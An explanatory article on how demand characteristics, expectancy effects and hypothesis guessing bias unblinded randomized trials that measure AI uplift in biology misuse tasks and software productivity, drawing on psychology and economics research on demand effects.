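# Demand characteristics and hypothesis guessing in unblinded AI uplift trials

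## Why participants in an AI uplift trial know their condition

An AI uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the system (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), then compare how well each arm did. Because assignment is random, the arms start out alike on average, so a difference at the end should come from the AI.

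A difference between the arms of a trial is weaker evidence of the AI's effect when participants know which arm they are in, and in these trials they nearly always do. Most can also work out what the researchers are looking for. Demand characteristics are all the cues in a study from which participants can infer what the researchers expect. Hypothesis guessing is a participant's inference, right or wrong, about what the study is meant to show. A participant who has made such a guess may work harder, become discouraged, or rely on the AI more than they would at home, which changes the measured difference between arms even though the AI system is the same.

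Researchers run these trials mainly to study misuse risk and productivity. Misuse-risk trials test whether an AI system helps untrained people do something dangerous, such as producing a virus. Productivity trials test whether it makes workers faster or better. An early productivity trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), gave programmers an incentive to write a small web server as quickly as possible and tested whether GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code in real time, sped them up. Later trials have tested software that drafts doctors' notes and tools that support clinical decisions. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) covers both.

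### How a trial runs

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the misuse-risk trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events, and took people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Volunteers had to give written consent and agree to random assignment. Everyone then completed safety training and a four-hour course in using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm only after this training.

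Both arms worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The control arm could use only the internet, while the AI arm could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. When they thought they had succeeded at a task, they handed in a sample. Staff who did not know which arm it came from tested it against a fixed criterion, such as the share of cells still alive.

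In some productivity trials, the same person works both with and without AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs waiting in a software project they helped to maintain, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal probability, whether the developer could use AI on each job. Developers did the jobs in any order they liked, usually recorded their screens, and reported their own hours. The outcome was the time spent on each of 246 jobs. This design is more open to bias than the laboratory trial in one respect, because the developers know the condition and also report the hours, though the recordings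 let the researchers check some of them.

The laboratory trial's size is the more typical of the two. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 110 participants for the studies discussed with researchers in the field.

Companies act on the results of uplift trials. In Anthropic's own trials, its models gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire bioweapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). METR wants productivity figures because AI that speeds up AI developers could accelerate AI progress. A company could release a dangerous model if the estimate of uplift is too low, or withhold a harmless one if it is too high.

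### Why researchers cannot blind the participants

Blinding means keeping participants, staff or graders unaware of who is in which arm. Drug researchers can often blind patients with a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the drug, because the drug acts on the body whether or not the patient knows what it is. An AI system helps only through what its user types and reads, so participants in both arms know whether they have it. Hong and colleagues say that blinding their participants was infeasible. Zhang and colleagues, who compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems, explain that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists".

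Such a placebo would have to be a sham AI, a tool that researchers present as AI assistance but that gives no real help. It might pass for a few minutes on a simple task, but over eight weeks, a participant who keeps asking it why their cells are dying would surely notice that it doesn't help. Researchers can also use an active control, a comparison arm that receives some other tool instead of nothing. This makes the arms more similar, but participants still know which tool they have. Internet access in the laboratory trial was not an active control, because both arms had it.

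Staff and graders, unlike participants, can be blinded. Hong and colleagues gave participants pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", had two couriers collect the samples, and mixed samples from both arms before testing. The couriers were the only staff who knew who was in which arm, and they had no part in grading or analysis. A grader who hoped that AI would help therefore could not favor the AI arm. The participants still knew their own arm, and working in a separate space from the other arm reminded them of it daily.

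### What gives the hypothesis away

Participants also learn what the researchers expect, often before they sign anything. The recruitment notice for Becker and colleagues' trial invited engineers "to test the effectiveness of AI software engineering tools", and the application link contained "ai-speedup". The instructions then began by welcoming participants to a "Human Uplift Pilot".

Consent adds to it. Ethics rules generally oblige researchers to explain the purpose and procedures of a study before anyone agrees to join, and a volunteer can hardly accept random assignment without hearing what the alternatives are. Preparation tells people more still. Hong and colleagues taught everyone to use LLMs so that both arms would start with the same familiarity, which is a good reason, but it also meant that control participants spent four hours learning to use a tool and then found it blocked.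 In the developer trial, the two time estimates for each job made every developer put in writing how much they expected AI to help. On average they forecast a saving of 24 percent. (The jobs took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, so the expectation did not simply fulfil itself.)

The plainest cue for people in the control arm is the ban on AI. A drug company can restrict access to an experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations of AI models, lists this difference among the problems with uplift studies and adds that performance bonuses may tempt people to cheat. Researchers therefore have to state the ban clearly and often have to enforce it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Zhang and colleagues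 had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab to avoid the same summaries, and encouraged the other participants to use the models.

By late 2025, when METR (2026) was running its second developer trial, more programmers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. Of the developers it surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One wrote: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Withholding tasks creates a selection problem, because those tasks never enter either side of the comparison. But a developer who dreads working without AI that much is also unlikely to work as they otherwise would when assigned to that condition.

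A neutral recruitment notice and staff who kept quiet about the hypothesis would not stop participants from guessing it, because participants read the news. Fortune's report on the first developer trial contrasted the result with a "dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost". Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for forecasts. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent, so people who had not read the recruitment notice were optimistic too.

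In misuse-risk research, it is harder to predict which result participants will think the researchers want. A novice growing cells with a chatbot's help may think the researchers want to expose a danger or to reassure the public, and could act on either guess.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Writers on uplift trials do not always separate the ways that knowing about the trial can change its result. Even the catalogue of validity threats in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the excitement of a new tool and the awareness of being watched in a single entry. The example of a programmer who has just learned that the next task allows AI helps to separate these effects.

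A demand effect is a change in participants' behavior caused by what they think the researchers expect. For example, a programmer who believes the researchers hope for a speed-up might skip a coffee break to oblige them. Pay can contribute to this effect. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compensation should not leave participants feeling indebted in a way that could alter the results.

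An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by the participant's own belief about what the treatment will do, regardless of what anyone else wants. For example, a programmer who is sure that AI will make the job easy may start with more confidence or check the code less carefully. Zhang and colleagues name this effect as a possible bias in their estimates.

A Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior that comes from knowing that one is being studied. For example, a programmer works more steadily because a screen recorder is running. The recorder also runs during tasks without AI, so the effect may be the same size in both conditions, in which case it cancels out when they are compared. Laboratory researchers cannot remove the effect because they have to watch novices for safety as well as for data.

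Experimenter expectancy occurs when researchers expect a certain result and this changes how they treat participants or judge the work. Becker and colleagues sometimes emailed developers tips on Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used, when the recordings showed an easy improvement. The tips were reasonable support for people learning a tool, but they could speed up only the tasks done with AI, and a developer could read them as a sign of what the researchers hoped to see.

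Blinded grading stops researchers' hopes from affecting the scores, but it doesn't address participants' beliefs. If researchers could hide their hypothesis completely, demand effects would shrink, but participants who trust AI would still trust it.

### How beliefs enter the measured difference

A little bookkeeping shows what these reactions can do to a result. Suppose that participants take a test with a maximum of 100 points, and that people without AI who did not react to the trial at all would average 50. Let T be the effect of the tool, e1 the belief-driven change in the AI arm, and e0 the belief-driven change in the control arm. The AI arm then averages 50 + T + e1 and the control arm averages 50 + e0. Subtracting the second from the first gives the observed difference, D:

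D = T + e1 − e0

Now let the tool be worth exactly 10 points and vary only the reactions.

| Reaction | e1 | e0 | AI arm | Control arm | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm tries harder, control arm gives up | +3 | −4 | 63 | 46 | 17 |
| Both arms try harder | +3 | +4 | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| AI arm trusts the tool too much | −5 | 0 | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Most of the excess in the top row's 17 comes from resentful demoralization, in which control participants feel deprived of the treatment and cut their effort or drop out. In the middle row, control participants instead work harder to match the treated group, which researchers call compensatory rivalry or the John Henry effect. The 5 in the bottom row comes from over-reliance, in which participants accept AI output they should have checked or rejected. The same tool could therefore look more than three times as useful in one trial as in another (17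 versus 5).

Only the gap between e1 and e0 affects D, so equal extra effort in both arms would leave D at 10. A trial yields one number, D, but the equation has three unknowns. An observed difference of 10 points could come from a tool effect of 10 points and participants who did not react, or from a tool effect of 3 points with e1 at +3 and e0 at −4. A larger sample would make the estimate of D more precise but would not separate the three terms. If the estimand, the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate, is T, the researchers need separate evidence about e1 and e0.

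This holds in any units. Researchers often report a standardized effect size (d or g), which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the three results in the table become 0.85, 0.45 and 0.25. When the outcome is time, the signs reverse because a lower number is better. When each person works in both conditions, e1 and e0 belong to the same people, who could hurry through the tasks with AI and work slowly on the rest.

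The formula holds only if the effects of belief and tool add up without interacting, which is doubtful. Participants without the AI cannot over-rely on it, and the harm from over-reliance among those who have it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Some of Becker and colleagues' developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment. Their slowdown was similar to that of developers who reported normal use, so the extra use may not have mattered much there. The same habit could have saved them time with a very reliable tool or wasted hours with a worse one. The size of e1 therefore depends partly on the tool, so even if researchers measured it with one model, they could not simply subtract it from the result for the next.

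## Three views on what unblinded results show

When researchers cannot remove the effect of participants' beliefs from a result, they disagree about what the result shows. Some treat belief as a confound, another possible cause that they must rule out before crediting the tool. Others accept that participants guess the hypothesis but doubt that this changes the result much when the task is hard and the scoring is objective. A third group counts belief as part of how people use a tool and sees no reason to remove it. Most of this debate began outside AI research, with the first view coming from psychology and the third from medicine, so applying these views to uplift trials is largely an inference.

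### Belief as a confound

A placebo should make patients in both arms of a drug trial equally likely to expect improvement, so expectation cannot explain a difference in their outcomes. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argue that psychologists also rule out expectation, but without justification, because their participants know which treatment they are getting. People who get an experimental therapy for anxiety probably expect to feel better, while people who get no treatment don't, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of the expectation.

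The usual solution is an active control. Boot and colleagues accept that this is better than no treatment, but while it equalizes the time participants spend, it can leave them with very different expectations. Simons gives an example in *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, a University of Illinois news release. People who train their memory intensively may expect to do better on other memory tests, while people who spend the same hours on crosswords or DVDs probably won't.

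Boot and colleagues checked this on studies in which people who practiced action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who practiced other games. In two surveys of 200 people each, respondents watched a video of either an action game (*Unreal Tournament*) or one of the usual control games (*Tetris* or *The Sims*). They then saw the tests and said whether practicing that game would improve their scores. Those who had watched the action game expected more improvement on exactly the tests where action-game players had improved more.

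The respondents never trained and may have guessed correctly what a fast game teaches, so the match does not prove that expectation caused the gains. But Boot and colleagues need to show only that nobody can tell the two explanations apart, which makes any claim that the treatment worked premature.

A treatment can pass their test. For *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, some of the same researchers surveyed people about aerobic and non-aerobic exercise. Respondents expected roughly equal mental benefits from both, and more from the non-aerobic kind on some tests, so expectation is a poor explanation for an advantage of aerobic exercise. Few researchers collect such evidence. According to *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, only 4 of 19 studies from 2016 to 2018 measured expectations.

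Simons said these problems affect "almost all intervention studies", but he was not discussing AI. If the argument is applied to uplift trials, researchers would have to show that both arms expected to do equally well on each task. That would be very hard to show, because people who have just learned that they are not allowed to use a chatbot are unlikely to expect to do as well as people who can use one. Giving them a better search engine would help only if they expected as much from it as the other arm expected from the AI.

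The analogy is weaker in one respect. People who train on a video game are tested afterwards without it, so researchers have to infer that something carried over, whereas participants in an uplift trial can use the tool while they work. If a chat log contains a step from the model that the participant then carried out correctly, researchers have some evidence of the tool's effect that doesn't depend on equal expectations.

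### Small effects on hard tasks

A guess about the hypothesis changes a score only if the participant wants to act on it and is able to. On a questionnaire, acting on it is easy, because the participant can tick a different box. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, a novice who badly wanted to please the researchers still needed the skill to keep cells alive, and staff who did not know which arm the novice was in tested the sample. Participants could also earn a bonus in either arm, so most of them presumably wanted to succeed already.

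Some researchers doubt that participants try to oblige experimenters even when it is easy. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found that telling online participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they behaved. The tasks, such as dividing money and judging a moral dilemma, required no special skill. Applying this result to laboratory work is again an inference, but a natural one, because people who do not oblige experimenters when they easily could are unlikely to do so when it is difficult.

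The argument can be put in numbers using the equation from the previous section, D = T + e1 − e0. Let b be the most that belief can move the average of either arm, up or down. The observed difference D can then miss the tool's effect T by at most 2b, which happens when belief pushes the arms in opposite directions:

D − 2b ≤ T ≤ D + 2b

If b is 2 points on the 100-point test, an observed difference of 17 means that the tool's true effect is between 13 and 21 points. An observed difference of 3 puts the effect between −1 and 7, so the tool might have no effect. The argument is therefore useful mainly when the observed difference is large relative to b.

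In an unblinded trial, a discouraged control arm could lower its average by much more than an eager AI arm could raise its own, because a participant can easily stop trying but cannot produce a virus through motivation alone. Completion time is also easier to change than success, since a programmer can finish sooner by skipping a check, with no new skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats effort as a serious rival explanation for measured uplift, because access to AI may itself make people more motivated, and recommends that researchers log active time and revisions.

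### Belief as part of the treatment

The case for leaving the effects of participants' beliefs in the result rests on a distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued that researchers often fail to decide which of the two problems they are solving. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, while a pragmatic trial helps someone choose between treatments in ordinary practice.

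The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells their example of a cancer treatment in which 30 days of chemotherapy make the tumor more sensitive to radiotherapy. The comparison arm gets radiotherapy alone. An explanatory researcher would make that arm wait until day 31 as well, so that only the chemotherapy differs. A pragmatic researcher would start the radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would delay it for a month without a medical reason. The two trials could both be right even if their results were opposite.

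The same reasoning applies to belief. Explanatory researchers use placebos to make belief equal in both arms and so isolate the mechanism they are testing. Pragmatic researchers don't equalize it, because patients in ordinary care will have beliefs too. *Understanding controlled trials* (Roland and Torgerson, 1998) defines the response in a pragmatic trial as the total difference between two treatments, including placebo effects.

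In eighteenth-century Paris, Franz Mesmer claimed to heal people with a force he called animal magnetism, and he proposed an unblinded randomized comparison between his patients and those of orthodox doctors. He was sure his patients would feel better, and they might have. But the royal commission that investigated him wanted to know whether the force had any physical basis, so it ran a blinded trial and found no evidence that it did.

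None of these writers was discussing AI, but their argument extends easily to it. A programmer whose employer buys an AI assistant will know that she has it, and her resulting confidence and carelessness will both affect her work. An employer deciding whether to buy it therefore wants to know T + e1. Even if researchers could isolate T, they would learn only how much AI helps people who do not know they are using it.

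This defense covers less than it first appears to, because the trial measures T + e1 − e0. People who lack a tool because nobody has released it have not been taught to use it and then denied access, as the control participants have. Control participants may sulk or compete in response, and the trial creates that reaction, just as it creates the month's wait for radiotherapy. It also creates the wish to please the researchers.

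The participants also have to resemble the eventual users. Schwartz and Lellouch wanted a pragmatic trial to draw its patients from the class to which its conclusions would apply. In misuse research that class consists of attackers, whom nobody can recruit. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers make do with students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and incentives differ. Let e1* be the belief-driven change among the real users. A trial meant to measure T + e1* is then off by

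(e1 − e1*) − e0

The pragmatic argument justifies ignoring this error only where there is reason to think it is small.

### Choosing the estimand

Paskov and colleagues address the dispute as it applies to uplift trials. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which dealt with misuse. The sample leaned heavily toward American institutions, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

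Paskov and colleagues' May 2026 revision lists expectancy effects among nine methodological challenges. Without blinding, a measured effect may reflect what users expect of AI as well as what the system can do. The 16 practitioners discussed blinding graders and analysts, which helps only in part. The researchers also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. They gave expectancy effects two stars out of three, meaning that earlier trials faced the problem but the standard remedies are inadequate for trials of language models. Only the risk that the model changes during the study received three stars. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. The passage on expectancy is the only one of the nine that quotes no practitioner, so it is hard to tell how many of them were worried about it.

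They mainly say that researchers must choose whether to treat expectation-driven behavior as a confound or as "an integral feature of realistic AI use", and they do not recommend either.

This choice of estimand determines which claims a researcher may make. If nothing else goes wrong, random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of being assigned to the AI arm, including the effect of any beliefs that assignment produces. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating that assignment to AI access caused a certain change in a certain population, compared with a named alternative, over a stated period. A claim about what the model itself can do also requires either equal expectations across arms or good evidence that expectations hardly matter.

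Including the effect of participants' beliefs about AI in the estimand makes trials harder to compare. If one team recruits enthusiasts and another recruits skeptics, they may get different results with the same model, even if neither makes a mistake. The results can also go out of date. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI now, when the safety question is how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. People's trust in AI may also have changed by then.

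### Why the direction of the error matters

Overestimating uplift can lead a company to adopt a tool too hastily after a productivity trial, but makes the company too cautious after a misuse trial.

Suppose a company restricts any model that adds at least 8 points on the 100-point test. If it relied on unblinded results, it would restrict the hypothetical tool from the previous section that adds 3 points but appeared to add 10. It would release the tool that adds 10 points but appeared to add 5 because participants relied on it too much.

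A pragmatist might object that 5 was the right answer for the 10-point tool, since real attackers may also trust it too much. That would be true of attackers who behave like the participants, but a patient attacker who learns to check the output would get closer to the full 10.

These errors are unlikely to cost the same. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, U the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

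pU > (1 − p)R

If U were, for illustration, 50 times R, restriction would be the better choice once p exceeded 1/51, or about 2 percent. A small measured difference between the arms would then justify release only if it made danger very unlikely. It cannot do so while rivalry in the control arm or over-reliance in the AI arm remains a plausible explanation for the result.

The inequality changes which course is cautious. Boot and colleagues worried that schools and patients would adopt treatments that do not work, so they wanted researchers to rule out expectation before crediting a treatment. A company that applied the same rule to a misuse trial would treat a measured uplift as unproven and might release the model. Boot and colleagues' reasoning about causes would still be sound, but the company should have to show that expectation explains the uplift before dismissing it.

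### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether people who have guessed a hypothesis act on it, and whether knowing that one is being studied or treated changes objective scores or mainly self-reports. It also concerns whether participants without AI give up or work harder, and whether those with AI gain from confidence or lose from misplaced trust. Researchers have begun to study this last question with sham AI. If all these effects proved small, people who call belief a confound would have few remaining objections to a large measured difference.

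Whether to include belief in the estimand depends on the research question, so evidence cannot settle it. Two researchers could agree on the values of T, e1 and e0 and still report different numbers, because one wants to know what the model can do and the other wants to know what will happen when people get it.

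## Whether people act on a hypothesis they have guessed

Participants in an uplift trial can usually work out what the researchers expect, but they may not act on it. Psychologists have argued since 1962 over how often people act on such guesses. That year Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher, tried to explain why volunteers would carry out boring and even noxious tasks because an experimenter asked them to. He concluded that most of them wanted to help science. He thought they assumed that a competent researcher would not set a worthless task, so they looked for the task's purpose and tried to confirm the hypothesis. Orne called such a participant a "good subject".

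*Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* (Corneille and Lush, 2023) describes how badly some of Orne's colleagues took his work on demand characteristics. Stanley Milgram, for example, was furious when Orne suggested that the volunteers in his obedience experiments, who appeared to think they were giving a stranger electric shocks, may have seen through the deception and played a role. Anyone could raise the same objection to almost any experiment, and asking the participants afterwards would not settle it, because a good subject might also pretend not to have guessed.

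Orne checked for demand characteristics with quasi-controls, in which researchers describe the experiment to people who do not receive the treatment and ask them to predict the results or to act as if they had received it. In hypnosis research, people who were only simulating behaved so much like hypnotized people that experimenters could not tell them apart. Boot and colleagues used a similar method when they surveyed people about how a video game would affect their test scores. Orne warned that a quasi-control can show that demand could have produced a result, but can never prove that it did.

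Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from outside experts, which work much like a quasi-control. If developers had behaved as the experts forecast, the trial would have found a large speed-up, but it found a slowdown. Some developers may still have tried to produce the expected speed-up, in which case the true slowdown was larger than the measured one.

### Participants who do not want to help

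Weber and Cook (1972) distinguished several other roles that participants take on. As *Demand Characteristics in UX Research* summarizes them, the faithful participant follows the instructions exactly, and the apprehensive participant worries about being judged and tries to make a good impression. A negativistic participant works against the hypothesis, behavior that Masling had named the "screw-you effect" in 1966.

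In a laboratory trial, a faithful novice follows the protocol and does not bias the result. An apprehensive one probably works harder in either arm, which biases the comparison only if one arm contains more such people or gives them more reason to worry. Good and negativistic participants shift the average in opposite directions. Suppose 30 percent of an arm raise their scores by 5 points to oblige the researchers, and 20 percent lower theirs by 5 points to spite them. The arm's average then rises by only half a point (0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), although half the participants reacted to the hypothesis. An average change near zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody reacted, though it is good evidence that the reactions had little effect on that particular result.

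### Noticing, wanting and being able

A demand effect occurs only if participants notice what the researchers expect, want to respond to it, and are able to. Many studies fail to produce one because participants don't notice. In *A fragile effect*, which tested whether imagining the future makes people more patient about money, only 15 percent of 82 participants identified the predicted result, while 39 percent guessed wrongly. Even telling participants what the researchers expect does not always produce an effect. Kersbergen, Whitelock and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis awareness as a demand characteristic in laboratory-based eating behaviour research*, gave 84 people cookies on two days. On the second day the rating sheets were purple, and the researcher told half the participants that purple reminds people of indulgence and would make them eat more. These participants ate no more than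 the others, but some of them had not believed the story. Those who did believe that the researchers expected them to eat more ate more than those who didn't. That comparison was exploratory, and the researchers had not randomly assigned belief, so hungrier people may have found the story easier to accept.

Asking participants whether they knew the hypothesis does not reliably identify those who did. Nichols and Maner (2008) told participants that people were expected to prefer pictures on the left of a screen, and the participants did prefer them. Corneille and Lush report that none of them admitted in interviews afterwards to knowing the hypothesis. Detailed questions can produce the opposite error, because they may suggest the hypothesis to someone who had never thought of it.

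Participants in an uplift trial are very likely to guess its hypothesis, so the most relevant experiments are those in which researchers told participants a hypothesis and then observed their behavior.

### A small average with a wide spread

Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which participants were told the hypothesis. On average, this moved their responses toward the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.30), which is about 4 points on a 100-point test with a standard deviation of 20 points.

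The average describes few of the studies well, because the true effect varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. Coles and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new case could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89, which on the same test means anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 18. The two standard deviations combine to about 0.33 (the square root of 0.28² + 0.18²). If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of them would go against the hypothesis, so demand can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

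*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found larger demand effects in person than online, and larger effects when different people received different cues than when the same people received several. Most of the studies tested students in a laboratory. By analogy, Hong and colleagues' biology trial, in which novices belonged to one arm and saw staff for eight weeks, is more exposed to these effects than a trial in which programmers work remotely in both conditions. The analogy is loose, because studies that differ in setting also differ in many other ways.

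### Weak cues and strong cues

How much people act on a cue depends a good deal on its wording. To develop a method for bounding demand effects, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some read a weak cue, which said what the researchers expected people to do. Others read a strong cue, which said they would be doing the researchers a favor if they acted in a certain way. According to Woodley and colleagues' summary, weak cues had no significant effect in nine of eleven games, and when they did shift behavior, the shift was usually about 0.13 standard deviations. Strong cues shifted it by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

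Woodley and colleagues tested weak cues again in three experiments with 2,252 experienced participants on Prolific, another recruitment site. They intended to validate a way of reducing demand effects, but found no demand effects. In the first experiment, a dictator game, each participant divided a real dollar with a stranger. Beforehand, some read that the researchers expected people to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected people to give less. In the second, participants said whether a veterinarian who infects animals for medical research should quit. In the third, participants looked at images that flashed by too quickly for most people to identify. The researchers told them the images were designed to increase, decrease or not change their warmth toward people who shared their politics. After each task, participants said what they thought the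 hypothesis was.

| What the researchers measured | Cue to expect more | No cue or neutral cue | Cue to expect less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the hypothesis was a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift | $0.35 | $0.32 | $0.31 |
| Believed the hypothesis was quitting | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Believed the hypothesis was more warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
| Change in warmth on a 100-point scale | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |

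The cues changed beliefs greatly in all three experiments, but none of the differences in behavior was statistically significant. Pooled across the experiments, cues to expect more shifted responses by 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.17), and cues to expect less shifted them by −0.05 (−0.16 to 0.06). A Bayesian analysis estimated these shifts at 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) and −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05), and put 99.98 percent of the probability on effects smaller than 0.20 in each direction.

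These figures are averages over everyone who received a cue, including people whose beliefs it did not change. In the dictator game, the cue to give more raised the share who held the matching belief by 43 percentage points and raised giving by 3.4 cents. If the cue affected giving only through that belief, the people whose beliefs changed gave about 8 cents more (3.4 ÷ 0.43), with an interval from roughly −2.5 to 18 cents. The experiment therefore does not rule out a sizable response among people newly convinced of the hypothesis. In an uplift trial, where nearly everyone is convinced, the averages in the table could understate the effect.

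Woodley and colleagues also checked whether compliant and contrary participants had cancelled each other out. In the third experiment, the cue to expect less warmth made responses more varied, as such a mixture would. But when the researchers tried to separate participants who complied from those who resisted, they found no such groups.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested strong cues in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*. They imagined a dishonest researcher who asks one group, as a favor, to make higher choices and the comparison group to make lower ones. Their participants were 236 undergraduates, 756 people on Mechanical Turk and 732 on Prolific. The request appeared in red on the decision screen, and in the undergraduate sessions a recording also read it aloud. Online, the request moved decisions by only about 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations. Among the undergraduates,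 the request for higher choices moved decisions by 0.10 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant, and the request for lower choices had no detectable effect.

These shifts were too small to reverse any expected result. For example, undergraduates' donations raised $7.65 more for a food bank when the researchers matched them than when they didn't. When the researchers asked students to give less with the match and more without it, the difference was still $6.20. The dishonest researcher's opposite requests produced a false statistically significant result only in the large online groups, and only where the true difference was close to zero.

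Winichakul and colleagues care mostly about the direction of an effect, which is what many economic theories predict. In an uplift trial, the size of the effect often matters too. The food bank effect stayed in the same direction but shrank by about a fifth. If a company restricts a model only above a certain level of uplift, a change of that size could alter its decision.

Even Woodley and colleagues' reassuring limit of 0.20 allows a large demand effect by this standard. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it allows 4 points of demand in each arm. If the AI arm does better to oblige the researchers and the control arm does worse, the measured difference grows by 8 points, which equals the company's threshold in the earlier example. The pooled estimates (0.07 and −0.05) imply a smaller increase of 2.4 points.

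In small trials, chance is a bigger problem than demand on this scale. In Hong and colleagues' trial, with 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.32 standard deviations on either side of the difference in average scores. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the potential impact of demand to be limited and say that good design normally deals with it. However, most of the designs they have in mind can at least disguise the hypothesis.

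### Knowing how the other arm should behave

Participants may also be unable to help the researchers because they don't know how. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, some respondents read an article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, while others read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. The researchers then asked respondents how willing they would be to allow the rally.

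Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson randomly gave some respondents a hint about the hypothesis or stated it in full. In some versions they told different people to expect opposite results. They then asked whether this information changed the experiment's result. In the notation used above, where D is the observed difference between the arms, they measured

D(told) − D(not told)

If telling people the hypothesis leaves the effect of the treatment itself (T) alone, T cancels out, and what remains is the change in e1 − e0, the gap between the belief-driven effects in the two arms. On average it was indistinguishable from zero. (The subtraction does not capture any demand effect among people who had guessed without help, and about a third of the uninformed respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list.)

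Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answering as the hypothesis predicted. If people had been able but unwilling to give the predicted answers, the money should have produced a demand effect. It did in some experiments, but the pooled results still showed no detectable change. They conclude that survey respondents have a limited ability to adjust their answers to researchers' expectations.

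One reason is that a respondent in a survey experiment sees only one version of the article. To help confirm the hypothesis, she would have to work out that another version exists and how its readers are likely to answer. Participants in an uplift trial already know that one arm has AI and the other doesn't, and which arm is supposed to do better. This reason for reassurance therefore doesn't apply to uplift trials, and a participant in the control arm can support the usual hypothesis by doing badly.

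### Participants with something to defend

People who care about a study's result may act against its hypothesis. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, found this among people who often play violent video games. The researchers told some of their 788 participants that the study aimed to confirm that such players are more aggressive, and told others that it aimed to confirm that they are not. Each participant then chose how long a supposed opponent would have to hear an unpleasant noise.

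When participants thought the researchers wanted to find no link, those who played more violent games chose longer blasts (a correlation of 0.18). When they thought the researchers wanted to find a link, the correlation disappeared (−0.01), because the regular players acted less aggressively. A second study measured aggression with a questionnaire in 1,182 people. The correlation was 0.28 when participants thought the researchers wanted no link, 0.12 when they had no information and 0.07 when they thought the researchers wanted one. Psychologists call this kind of resistance to perceived pressure reactance.

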